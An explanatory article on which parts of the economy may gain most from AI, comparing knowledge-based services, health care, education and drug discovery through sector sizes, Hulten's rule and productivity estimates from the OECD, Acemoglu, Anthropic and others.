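# Which parts of the economy stand to gain most from AI: health care, education, drug discovery and physical work

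## How large each sector is and what it means for one to gain

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects some parts of the economy much more than others. The systems that have spread fastest since 2022 are large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. They work best on jobs done entirely on a screen. Much of what people pay for, such as a hip operation, a year of primary school or a new roof, happens elsewhere, and most of the cooking, cleaning and care done at home is unpaid. It is therefore unclear where AI will bring the largest gains.

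Some economists and AI researchers expect the largest gains in knowledge-based services such as software, law and finance, since AI can already do a large part of that work. Some look to health care and education, because both are very large and have grown steadily more expensive. Others put scientific research first, especially drug discovery, because one discovery can bring benefits for decades. Still others think AI could be most valuable doing ordinary labour of every kind, including physical labour by robots. These people disagree partly about what AI can do and partly because they are measuring different things, so it helps to begin with the sizes of the sectors and what "gain" means.

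### Spending and jobs

The United States spent $5.3 trillion on health in 2024, or $15,474 per person, according to the *NHE Fact Sheet* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that keeps the official accounts of health spending. That was 18.0% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year for final use. The share was 5% in 1960, according to the Conversable Economist blog post *US Health Care Expenditures* (2025). CMS projects that it will reach 18.7% in 2026 and 20.6% in 2034, as summarised in the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*.

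Retail prescription drugs cost $467 billion in 2024, about 9% of health spending and 1.6% of GDP. The true total is higher because the retail figure omits drugs that patients receive in a hospital or doctor's office, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. The drug industry's research spending is smaller still, at $83 billion in 2019, or roughly 0.4% of US GDP that year, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The case for drug discovery therefore has to rest on what new drugs do for the people who take them, rather than on the size of the sector.

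Health care looks less than half as large when measured by value added instead of spending. Value added is what a sector sells minus what it buys from other sectors. A bakery that sells $1,000 of bread a day and buys $400 of flour, gas and packaging adds $600. GDP is the sum of value added across all sectors. Private health care, social assistance and education together made up 8.7% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026), which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes from official data. Private education alone was 1.1% in late 2025, FRED shows. These figures are lower than the 18% for health spending mostly because the two measures count different things. When a hospital buys a pill, CMS counts the pill as health spending, but the value added belongs to the manufacturer. Scanners and insurers' overheads are treated the same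 way, and public hospitals and public schools are counted under government. Spending is the better guide to how much people could save if care became cheaper, while value added better reflects how much work is done inside private clinics and hospitals.

Other rich countries spend much less on health care. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, puts its members' average health spending at 9.3% of GDP in 2024, with about one job in nine in health or social care. The comparable US figure is 17.2%, a little below the CMS number because the OECD leaves out investment such as new hospital buildings. *Paying More for Less*, from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, puts Germany next at 12.3% and lists France at 11.5%, the United Kingdom at 11.1% and Japan at 10.6%. An AI tool that cut the cost of care by the same percentage everywhere would save the United States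 about 1.6 times as large a share of national income as Japan.

Education is smaller and varies less. OECD members spent an average of 4.7% of GDP on it in 2022, with 3.3% going to primary and secondary schools and 1.4% to colleges and universities, according to the OECD's *Key system-level indicators of education finance*. The United States spent 3.5% below college level, close to the average, according to *Expenditure on educational institutions as a percentage of GDP*, a table from Germany's research ministry (BMFTR). But only Norway, the United Kingdom, Israel and Chile rank above the United States for education spending as a whole, according to a chart in Schleicher's *Education at a Glance 2025* (2025). The extra American spending must therefore be on colleges and universities, where students and their families pay comparatively high fees.

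Counting jobs instead of dollars narrows the distance between the two sectors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), reported 159.3 million US payroll jobs in October 2026, of which the sectors in question had these shares:

| Sector | Jobs (millions) | Share of payroll jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 18.6 | 11.7% |
| Social assistance, such as child care and family services | 5.4 | 3.4% |
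| Education, public and private | 14.9 | 9.3% |
| Information, finance and insurance, and professional, scientific and technical services | 20.3 | 12.7% |
| Manufacturing, construction, and transport and warehousing | 27.7 | 17.4% |

Information, finance and professional services, a rough stand-in for knowledge-based services, together employ only slightly more people than health care. Of the two, health care is the one still adding jobs, with 42,000 in October, a quarter of the national increase.

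### How much work needs a body

Sector totals combine different kinds of work. A hospital employs surgeons, cleaners and billing clerks, and AI that runs on a computer affects only some of what they do. Here, remote work means tasks that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection. Physical work means tasks that need a body on site, including skilled ones such as surgery. Estimates of how much of the economy falls into each category vary widely between sources.

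The best-known estimate of how many US jobs people can do from home comes from the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, who studied the question early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They classified nearly 1,000 occupations using survey answers in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each job involves. For instance, they treated daily outdoor work, or using email less than once a month, as signs that a job has to be done on site. They concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid about 46% of all wages. That means they paid about 45% more on average than other jobs.

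Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used the same database to study which tasks an AI that controls a computer might soon take over. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% of tasks came out as remote. The similarity to 37% is misleading, because only 13% of occupations have all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and only 18% have all of their top three. Barnett suspects that the pandemic lowered the standard for what counts as doing a job from home. For example, a doctor can see patients by video in an emergency, but the patients may get worse care.

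*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) starts from the 29.6% of US workers who need to use their feet or legs on the job, according to a 2023 government survey of job requirements. Other measures give similar figures, with 34.0% of workers doing no typing and manual occupations earning 30% of all pay. But manual occupations hold 44% of all jobs, so the claim that about 30% of work is physical is right for pay but not for headcount. These shares of pay and jobs imply that manual jobs pay, on average, a little more than half as much as other jobs.

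None of these tests matches what Kording and Marinescu mean by physical work, which includes surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching because the person has to be in the room. The keyboard test, for example, wrongly excludes teachers because they type. The 30% figure therefore makes more sense as a floor. At the high end, Barnett's labels imply that about two thirds of tasks need someone present. The first figure is a share of workers and the second a share of tasks, so the gap between them is only a rough guide, but it leaves room for a lot of work that is neither manual labour nor desk work. That includes nursing, teaching and a large part of what the health and education sectors do.

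Official job statistics don't fully count physical work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 33.9 million people in farming, construction, repair, production and transport occupations in October 2026, about a fifth of everyone in work, but that total leaves out cooks, cleaners and care workers.

### Productivity, exposure and cost disease

Productivity is output per unit of input. In the bakery, labour productivity is the number of loaves baked per hour worked. If the owner buys a second oven and the same staff bake 20% more bread, labour productivity rises by 20%, but the owner has to pay for the oven. If a better schedule gets 20% more bread from the same staff and ovens, total factor productivity rises, meaning output relative to labour and capital combined. AI can raise productivity in either way. A robot is extra capital, like the oven, while a program that finds the better schedule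 costs little and gets more output from the existing staff and equipment.

Exposure is a looser notion, the share of a job's or a sector's tasks that AI could speed up substantially. The bakery's bookkeeper has high exposure and the baker has very little. A high exposure figure is a guess about potential, which may never be realized. The bookkeeper may never use the program, or may spend the hour it saves on something that doesn't help the bakery sell bread.

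Cost disease, or the Baumol effect (after the economist William Baumol), is the rise in the relative price of services whose productivity grows slowly. A haircut takes about as long as it did in 1960, while factory workers turn out far more per hour. Factories can therefore pay more, and barber shops have to raise wages too or lose their staff. Because barbers don't cut more hair per hour to cover the higher wages, the price of a haircut rises relative to the price of a television. Teaching and nursing have the same problem. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) adds that as jobs shift towards these services, total productivity growth can slow too. Since the end of 2023, health and social care have added jobs three to four times as fast as overall payrolls in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

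Cost disease explains only part of the large rise in American health spending since 1960. CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights* attributes the growth in spending in 2023 and 2024 mainly to greater use of care and changes in the kinds of care people use, rather than to higher prices.

Two things are complements when each needs the other to be of much use, and substitutes when one can replace the other. In Kording and Marinescu's example of complements, a better recipe helps a cook, but recipes alone can't make dinner. A bus and a train between the same two towns are substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. Much of the argument over AI is about whether this number is above or below 1.

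### From one sector's gain to the whole economy's

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a rule that converts a cost saving in one sector into a gain for the whole economy. For small changes it comes down to one multiplication:

gain in total output ≈ (the sector's sales ÷ GDP) × (percentage fall in the sector's costs)

If a sector with 18% of output cuts its costs by 10%, it can make the same amount with 10% fewer workers and materials. The freed resources, 1.8% of the economy's total, can be used to make other things, so total output rises by about 1.8%. If a sector with 2% of output halves its costs, total output rises by only about 1%, even though halving costs is a far greater technical feat. These numbers are invented, though 18% and 2% are close to the shares of US health care and medicines.

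Sales here means gross output, which includes what a sector sells to other industries, as FRED's *Gross Output by Industry* explains. Cheaper steel lowers the cost of every car and building that contains it, so the right weight is all the steel sold, not just the steelmakers' value added. The rule also assumes that prices stay close to costs and that workers a sector no longer needs find equally useful work elsewhere. Neither assumption is safe for patented drugs or for care that an insurer pays for.

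Multiplying a sector's share of the economy by its fall in costs is less accurate for large changes, because the share itself changes as costs fall. Suppose 18 of an economy's 100 workers are in health care, and the cost of care halves three times while people want exactly as much care as before. The first halving frees 9 workers for other jobs, the second 4.5 and the third 2.25, or about 16 in all. Multiplying by the original 18% each time would give 27, but even if care became free, it could release only 18 workers.

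That result assumes that people want a fixed amount of care. If they instead kept spending 18% of their income on it, buying more as it got cheaper, then under the standard formula a hundredfold fall in costs would more than double total output. The choice of assumption hardly matters for a 10% saving, where the gain is 1.8% if the amount of care is fixed and 1.9% if the share of income is fixed. It matters more for the 2% sector whose costs halve, where the gains are 1.0% and 1.4% respectively.

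When a sector becomes more productive, its share of the economy can shrink or grow. Barnett contrasts farming, which made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies and is now 1–2% of US GDP, with British textiles, which became a central industry once machines made cloth cheap. People can eat only so much, but they wanted much more cloth.

Hulten's rule does not work for new products. A drug for a disease that had no treatment does not lower an existing cost, and before its launch it had no share of output to multiply by.

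### Four things "gain" can mean

Suppose a clinic installs an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, and it saves each doctor half an hour a day. If the doctors use the time to see more patients, the clinic's output rises, and GDP should rise with it. Most economists mean this kind of increase when they talk about a gain, and it is what Hulten's rule estimates. It is hard to observe in public services because patients in a public system do not pay a market price for a consultation. Statisticians therefore have to estimate how much health care the country has produced, and Haver Analytics warns that they may miss improvements such as shorter waits and fewer errors.

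The clinic could instead see the same patients and charge them less. Lower prices leave people with more money to spend on other things, but the sector's share of GDP may shrink because it has become more efficient. A change in that share is therefore hard to interpret without separating price from quantity. In 2025, for example, US health spending grew by 7.3%, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. Health prices rose by only 2.6%, the same as consumer prices in general, so most of the increase came from more care. CMS expects health prices to rise faster than general inflation over the rest of the decade.

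Investors tend to measure the gain by the revenue of whoever sells the AI scribe, which can be a poor guide to how much society benefits. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months. At that rate, a seller has to double its volume twice a year to keep its revenue constant, and buyers keep most of the benefit. Revenue can also overstate the benefit to society. Software that helped a hospital claim more from insurers for the same treatment would earn its vendor good money without making anyone healthier.

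The doctors might also go home half an hour earlier. They would be better off, but the clinic's output, prices and accounts would not change. GDP misses much larger gains. The OECD reports that, on average across its member countries, 8.2% of people who had a heart attack in 2013 died within 30 days, compared with 6.5% in 2023. GDP includes the cost of treating them but not the value of the extra years of life. It also leaves out unpaid cooking, cleaning and care, so a machine that did the laundry would add its purchase price to GDP, but the time it saved would not count. The statistics can miss losses too. Barnett suspects that when doctors moved to video calls in 2020, any fall in the quality of care went largely unrecorded.

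## The view that knowledge-based services will gain most

People who expect knowledge-based services to gain most argue that industries will gain more where AI can already do more of the tasks. They expect software, law, finance, telecoms, publishing, media, accounting and consulting to benefit most, and farming, fishing, mining and construction to benefit least.

In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) turn this view into forecasts for 65 US industries. They project that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. After ten years at that rate, the economy would produce about 9% more from the same labour and capital.

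### Gain per task, exposure and adoption

For each industry, the forecast multiplies three numbers:

ten-year productivity gain = (average gain on an exposed task) × (share of tasks exposed) × (share of firms that adopt AI)

Suppose AI could raise productivity by an average of 30% on 80% of the tasks at insurance companies, and 40% of insurers adopt it. The industry's productivity would then rise by 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40, or 9.6%.

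The 30% figure is the same for every industry. Filippucci, Gal and Schief list the seven studies that support it in the *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*. Six are randomised trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without an AI tool. Three studies cover programmers, and the others cover call-centre staff (mostly in the Philippines), business consultants, professionals writing documents, and British adults doing email and text exercises. The gains range from 15% in the call centres to 56% for programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They average 37%, or 31% without the programming studies.

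The choice of 30% is cautious in one way, because the average gain is above 50% once the OECD economists convert all the results to output per hour. Several of the studies report time saved, and a worker who needs 40% less time for each task can finish 67% more tasks in an hour. But the choice is also bold, because all seven studies cover office work and the forecast applies their average to exposed tasks in hospitals, schools and farms.

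The exposure figures are based on *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues judged whether a language model could roughly double the speed at which people do each task in the O*NET job database. They made one judgement for the 2023 models alone and another for those models with extra software built around them. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues totalled the results by sector in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025). In knowledge-based services, 50% of tasks count as exposed with the models alone and up to 80% with the extra software. In farming, mining and construction, the share is about 10% to 30%.

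The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts a firm as an adopter only if it uses AI regularly in its core business. An employee who sometimes drafts an email with a chatbot does not qualify. By this standard, official surveys put adoption at only 5% to 15% of firms in 2024, so the forecast has to assume how fast AI will spread, based on older technologies. It uses an increase of 23 percentage points if AI spreads like electricity, 40 if it spreads like the internet and personal computers, and 60 if it spreads like mobile phones. The phone figure counts individual users, who can adopt a device faster than a company can reorganise to use a new technology.

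Putting the low and high values together gives the following ten-year gains:

| Sector and scenario | Gain per task | Tasks exposed | Firms adopting | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based services, 2023 models alone, slow adoption | 30% | 50% | 23% | 3.5% |
| Knowledge-based services, extra software, faster adoption | 30% | 80% | 40% | 9.6% |
| Manual sectors, 2023 models alone, slow adoption | 30% | 10% | 23% | 0.7% |
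| Manual sectors, extra software, faster adoption | 30% | 30% | 40% | 3.6% |

The gap between sectors is wider in *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence*, where the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate ten-year productivity gains of 1–2% in farming, fishing and mining and 15–20% in computing, finance and professional services. With 80% of tasks exposed, a gain of 15–20% requires roughly 60% to 80% of firms to adopt AI. The top figures therefore depend on these industries adopting AI well ahead of the rest, which the economists assume in one scenario because these industries are ahead today.

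To estimate the gain for the whole economy, they weight each industry's gain by its size, much as Hulten's rule does, and add the benefit to customers whose suppliers become cheaper. They also account for the drag from the sectors that AI helps least, and find it small as long as workers and capital can move between industries. The five most exposed groups of industries make up about a quarter of the US economy. If each gained 15–20%, total output would rise by about 4–5% over the decade. The highest of the main 2024 projections is 0.6 points a year, or about 6% over the decade, so in that projection these five groups would supply most of the gain.

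*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) ranks 43 sectors by exposure to AI, with the extra software included. Finance and insurance come first, followed by IT services, publishing and broadcasting, professional and technical services, electronics manufacturing, telecoms, real estate, education, wholesale and retail trade, and, in tenth place, health and social care. Drug manufacturing is 17th, construction 37th and farming last. Education and health care both involve a lot of writing, from lesson plans to clinical notes, which probably explains much of their position. Because health care is so large, it could have one of the largest gains in dollars despite ranking tenth.

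### The same approach with different inputs

Estimates built in this way suggest that AI could add between about 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. The lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, whose paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gave the OECD economists their starting point. Acemoglu takes 19.9% of tasks as exposed and assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. On those tasks, AI cuts labour costs by 27%, and labour makes up 57% of the total cost. Multiplying the four numbers gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over the decade. If firms also invest in more equipment as they become more productive, labour productivity rises by about 1%, or 0.1 points a year.

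Acemoglu's gain per task is almost the same as the OECD's, 27% against 30%, but the two estimates differ in how much work AI affects. Acemoglu's first two numbers limit AI to under 5% of all tasks, while in the OECD's high scenario 40% of firms use AI on every exposed task. The OECD economists also leave out the 57%, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner frees up the desk and the computer too.

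Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated the gain per task from its own users' conversations in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user had spent with it. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI saved about 80% of the time. The researchers matched the tasks to occupations, weighted them by pay, and assumed that the whole economy would adopt today's AI within ten years. They calculated that AI would then add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points to total factor productivity growth.

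The 80% is probably too high, because Claude could not see the time people spent checking and fixing the work after the conversation ended. The researchers also tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The estimates were only a little less accurate than the developers' own forecasts (a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.50). The researchers had no such test for other kinds of work.

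In 2026 Anthropic repeated the calculation, this time allowing for tasks that Claude fails to complete. Claude succeeded at about two thirds of the tasks that call for a college degree, for example. Multiplying each time saving by the chance of success lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 for conversations in the Claude app, and to 1.0 for the harder tasks sent through the programming interface, mostly by business customers.

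Anthropic's results support the view that knowledge-based services gain most. Software developers account for 19% of the gain in the 2025 estimate, general managers for about 6%, marketing specialists for 5%, customer service staff for 4% and secondary school teachers for 3%. Health care contributes little, mainly because few of its tasks appear in the conversations and the researchers count missing tasks as no gain. A hospital's use of AI inside its own records system, for example, would not appear in this sample. The low figure for health care is so weak evidence against a gain there, and it conflicts with the OECD's ranking of health care as tenth out of 43.

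At the top of the range, Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gets a gain of 20% over a decade, about 1.8 points a year, from Acemoglu's own formula. In Merali's experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Chance decided whether they worked alone or with one of 13 language models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute at a fixed rate per task, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by a further 8%. Merali extends this trend to the middle of the decade, by which time a worker with AI would be 2.75 times as productive as one without, a gain of 175%. Merali then assumes that using AI always pays, which removes Acemoglu's 23%, and multiplies the rest:

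0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 ≈ 20%

This last step overstates the result. Acemoglu's 27% is a saving in labour costs, and a saving cannot exceed 100%. A worker who is 2.75 times as fast saves 64% of the time, and using 64% in the formula gives a gain of about 7% over the decade. Anthropic's method, which uses logarithms, would give about 11%. It in effect assumes that people keep spending the same share of their income on the work as it gets cheaper. Either figure is still at least ten times Acemoglu's 0.7%, partly because Merali assumes that the models improve and that every firm adopts them.

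| Estimate | Gain on an affected task | Work that AI reaches | Labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 27% lower labour cost | 23% of the 19.9% of tasks exposed | about 0.1 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, United States | 30% | exposed tasks, in 30% to 60% of firms by 2034 | 0.4–1.3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 80% less time | all tasks seen in Claude conversations, in all firms | 1.8 |
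| Anthropic, 2026 | the same, times the chance of success | as in 2025 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Merali | 175% more output | 19.9% of tasks, in all firms | about 1.8 |

The OECD range also depends on the adoption rate it assumes. The top of its US estimate was 0.9 points of labour productivity when the fastest scenario had 40% of firms using AI. A later version raised that share to about 60%, and the top of the estimate rose roughly in proportion, to 1.3 points.

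### Why the gain differs between countries

If knowledge-based services gain most, countries that specialise in them should gain more than countries that specialise in manufacturing. In Filippucci and colleagues' comparison of the G7 economies, the five groups of industries most exposed to AI make up about 25% of the economy in the United States and 23% in the United Kingdom, but only around 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany. The researchers project that AI will add 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.2–0.8 in Italy and Japan.

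The mix of industries can explain only part of that gap. If a tenth of an economy shifted from industries with 30% of their tasks exposed to industries with 80%, the economy's overall exposure would rise by only 5 percentage points. Adoption matters more. The economists expect 30% to 60% of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany to use AI in their core business by 2034, against 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. At the low end of both ranges, that difference alone would halve the gain.

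The two explanations are also hard to separate. The United Kingdom and Japan have no comparable surveys of adoption, so the economists estimate it from each country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. The mix of industries therefore affects the estimates for those two countries twice, through exposure and through adoption.

### Old models, robots and new science

Adoption and the gain per task mostly affect the size of the total gain, while the ranking of sectors depends on the exposure scores. The main objection to this view is about those scores. Eloundou and colleagues scored tasks against the models of 2023, which were much weaker than today's, and considered only software, not robots. The forecasts also leave out any new science that AI makes possible. A ranking built on these scores and forecasts will almost inevitably put office work first.

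The OECD economists' wider measure of exposure partly addresses the problem of old models by including software that did not exist in 2023. Filippucci and colleagues accept that the gain per task could grow as models improve, and Merali's results suggest that it does. Better models could also change the order of the sectors, and a newer OECD measure (2026) gives some idea of how. It compares current AI with what each occupation requires in nine areas, including social and physical abilities. AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of administrative work and routine information processing. It is furthest from meeting those of occupations that need judgement in context, an understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions. Office work still scores high, but clerks are more exposed than senior lawyers, which makes the lead of professional services less certain.

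Filippucci and colleagues also ran a scenario in which AI combined with robotics helps with physical tasks. Total gains were larger than in their main scenarios and spread much more evenly across sectors. The scenario assumes that 40% of firms adopt the technology and uses the same 30% gain per task, although that number comes from people working at keyboards. It illustrates how capable robots would change the forecast but gives no evidence about whether or when they will arrive. It also shows that the low ranking of farming and construction depends on leaving robots out.

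The economists leave the question of new science open, and say long-run growth depends heavily on whether AI speeds up innovation. Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio tried to include this effect in a model they presented at the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026) session, in which AI also makes it cheaper to produce new software, designs and other knowledge that firms then use. Their central estimate is a gain of up to 1 point a year in US labour productivity growth and about 0.3 points in Europe. The US figure is within the OECD's range, so at least in this model, counting innovation does not make the total much larger. But the model builds on recent investment in software and other intangible assets, so it would miss a breakthrough in medicine or materials with no precedent in that record.

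## The view that health care and education will gain most

OECD economists ranked 43 sectors by exposure to AI, with education eighth and health care tenth. The argument that these two will gain most starts from their size rather than their exposure. In the United States, cutting health care costs by 5% would save 0.9% of GDP, slightly more than halving the cost of all retail prescription drugs would save.

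The work also suits language models, because doctors, nurses and teachers spend much of their day talking, explaining, judging and keeping records. Sahni, Stein and colleagues, in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending*, put administration at nearly a quarter of US health spending. They add that labour productivity in US health care has fallen over the past few decades, and that education is the only service industry that has done worse. In 1967 William Baumol predicted that city budgets would keep rising because schools and hospitals had so little scope to become more productive. If AI can speed up the talking and the paperwork, these sectors have the most room to improve.

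Health care and education also make up a growing share of the economy. Health care and related roles accounted for roughly 95% of the 130,000 jobs the United States added in January 2026, according to a column in Newsday.

### What AI could save in health care

Sahni and two other McKinsey consultants, with the Harvard economist David Cutler, estimated that the AI available in 2022 could cut US health spending by 5–10% within five years without harming quality or access. That is $200–360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. The same percentages of 2024 spending would be about $265–530 billion.

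They built the estimate from the bottom up. For hospitals, they began with 2019 revenue of $1,192 billion and subtracted profits to get costs of $1,096 billion. About $508 billion of that paid for clinical staff. They judged that AI tools for quality and safety, such as software that warns when a patient is getting worse, could save 3–5% of this amount after running costs, or $15–25 billion. They repeated the calculation for each kind of tool and each part of the system:

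| Part of the system | Costs in 2019 ($ billion) | Yearly saving ($ billion) | Saving as a share of costs | Part of the saving from administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1,096 | 60–120 | 5–11% | about 40% |
| Doctors' practices | 711 | 20–60 | 3–8% | about 50% |
| Private insurers | 1,135 | 80–110 | 7–10% | about 20% |
| Public insurers | 511 | 30–40 | 5–7% | about 20% |
| Other care, such as dentists and home health | 817 | 10–30 | 1–4% | about 50% |

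The costs in the table add up to more than the country spent on health that year, because most of an insurer's costs are payments to hospitals and doctors. When an insurer avoids paying for a second hospital stay, the hospital loses the income.

Administration accounts for only about 35% of the total saving, although it is the work AI does most easily. The rest comes from medical costs, often through better planning. One regional hospital's operating rooms looked fully booked but were in use only about 60% of the time. The hospital used an algorithm to forecast how much time each surgeon needed and propose a new schedule, which increased open time by 30% without any surgeon operating faster. AI can therefore save money on physical work by scheduling it better, at least until the schedule is full.

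The percentages are much less certain than they look in the table. Sahni and colleagues based them on their own experience with clients because there were few experiments, and they say that their evidence is less rigorous than economists usually expect. In one case, an insurer used AI to find the members most likely to return to hospital and had care managers contact them. Readmissions in the group fell by about 55%. Sahni and colleagues describe no comparison group, and people selected after a bad year often do better the next year anyway.

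The estimate also assumes that every organisation adopts the tools fully. It leaves out set-up costs, estimated at 1 to 1.5 times a year's savings, or roughly $200–540 billion. But it also leaves out generative AI, the kind behind today's chatbots, so the potential savings may now be larger. Savings on this scale have yet to show up in total US health spending, which grew by 7.3% in 2025.

Sahni, O'Gorman and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in August in *The Value Opportunity from Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Health Care Spending*. A month later, Sahni and other economists compared AI with other ways of restraining spending in the medical journal JAMA. The physician Jeff Levin-Scherz summarises their results in *A critical look at what initiatives can control US health care spending* (2026). To keep health spending below 20% of GDP in 2034, the US would have to spend $242 billion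 less than currently projected. The economists attribute over 60% of the largest saving they think possible to AI, and 22% to the next largest item, paying hospitals no more than cheaper clinics for the same outpatient treatment.

Levin-Scherz doubts the AI figure. Hospitals and doctors already use AI to justify higher bills, and they may keep any savings on administration. Earlier diagnosis can also lead to more use of expensive new drugs. AEI's *AI’s Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025) attributes the problem to how hospitals are paid. When insurers pay for each service, a hospital would lose income if it used AI to remove unnecessary care. For that reason, Kocher, Zhao and Duffy expect AI to raise total costs in the short to medium term, even as it improves access and treatment.

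People who are more hopeful about savings tend to look for organisations with different incentives. Kev Coleman of the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, calls AI one of the most promising tools for reducing health spending. In *Could the VA Be the Key to Lowering the Cost of American Health Care?*, he proposes starting with the government's hospitals for military veterans, where cutting costs would not conflict with the organisation's interests. Disagreements about spending are only partly about the size of the gain, though, because if AI leads to more care and that care is useful, patients gain even as spending rises.

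### Why schools are harder to make cheaper

The same argument implies a smaller saving in education. A saving of 5–10% on US schools below college level would be worth 0.2–0.4% of GDP, about a fifth of what the same percentage would save in health care.

Pay and benefits make up roughly four fifths of the running costs of US public schools, so a school that wants to save much money has to employ fewer staff for each pupil. A school with 500 pupils in classes of 25 needs 20 teachers. If AI halves the time they spend on marking, they have more free time, but the school still pays 20 salaries. To cut that bill, it would have to raise class sizes to about 28, which would take 18 teachers and save 10% of teaching salaries.

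Parents would probably object to having fewer teachers, and AI does not make a class of 28 easier to supervise. The larger potential gain in education is therefore better learning for the same money. If AI tutors deliver that, the benefit will appear years later in what pupils can do and earn, not in schools' accounts.

### The argument from public budgets

European governments mostly pay for schools and hospitals out of taxes, so cheaper public services would leave them with more money or let them offer more. It is tempting to conclude that AI will relieve strained budgets simply by making the economy grow. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, tested this with a model of the 27 EU countries and found that growth alone does not help much. Their starting point is a piece of budget arithmetic:

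deficit = spending on public services − taxes on labour − taxes on capital − taxes on consumption − everything else (net)

When AI takes over tasks from workers, some income moves from wages to the owners of machines and software, and most EU countries tax that income less. If a country taxes wages at 40% and capital income at 20%, moving 1% of national income from wages to capital reduces government revenue by 0.2% of national income. In the main version of the model, automation also raises wages across the economy. Public services use a lot of labour, so their relative cost rises, an effect known as cost disease.

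In the main scenario, automation moves 5% of tasks from workers to capital in private firms and 2.5% in public services. Each of these tasks initially costs 20% less. Output grows by 12%, but the deficit rises by nearly 1 point. Almost all of the increase comes from lost tax revenue, and cost disease adds less than 0.1 points. The deficit rises even when automation is as fast in public services as in private firms.

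The result depends heavily on how much governments expand their services. It assumes that people want more care and schooling as they get richer, and that governments provide it. If governments instead hold services fixed in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. Between these two cases, public services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, compared with the 11.3% that people would want. Bastani and colleagues also assume that cash benefits such as pensions grow as fast as GDP. If benefits only keep pace with prices or wages, the saving cancels the rise in the deficit.

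The argument is more hopeful when AI makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. In that case, Bastani and colleagues find that budget pressure falls if productivity grows proportionally more in public services than in private firms, and rises if it grows more in private firms. An AI tool that helps nurses more than programmers therefore eases the cost disease in schools and hospitals, while one that helps only software companies worsens it.

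Current evidence suggests that AI can do less for health care and education than for some other sectors. A 2026 study of Sweden, cited by Bastani and colleagues, found that AI could improve efficiency less in welfare services than in other sectors, though the gap narrowed from 2013 to 2022. The OECD's ranking of industries by exposure to AI, with finance and IT at the top, also supports this. The public-finance argument therefore gives governments a reason to direct AI towards schools and hospitals, but it is weaker as a forecast that they will gain most.

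### Has medicine really stagnated?

This view rests largely on the idea that health care keeps getting more expensive because it cannot become more productive. Recent work by economists, including one who helped produce the 5–10% estimate, makes that idea less certain.

Cutler and Klarnet (2026), in *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?*, compared US health spending with the government actuaries' 2010 forecast. Health spending was 17.2% of GDP in 2010. Extending the forecast to 2024 gives 21.2%, but the actual figure was 18.0%, which made spending $977 billion, or 15%, lower than expected. Spending grew more slowly relative to GDP than in any other 14-year period since 1960, although the theory of cost disease predicted fast growth.

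They attribute the slowdown to these causes:

| Cause | Share of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in prices | about 24% |
| New treatments that save money, such as drugs that prevent emergencies | about 21% |
| Lower demand, for example because patients pay more themselves or insurers restrict care | 10–26% |
| Better health for other reasons, perhaps including less smoking | 7% |
| Treatments that get cheaper with time, such as drugs that lose their patents | 6% |

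Between 16% and 32% remains unexplained. Only some of this is productivity in the ordinary sense. A drug that prevents a heart attack gives patients better health for less money, but an insurer that refuses to pay for a scan may just leave them with less care.

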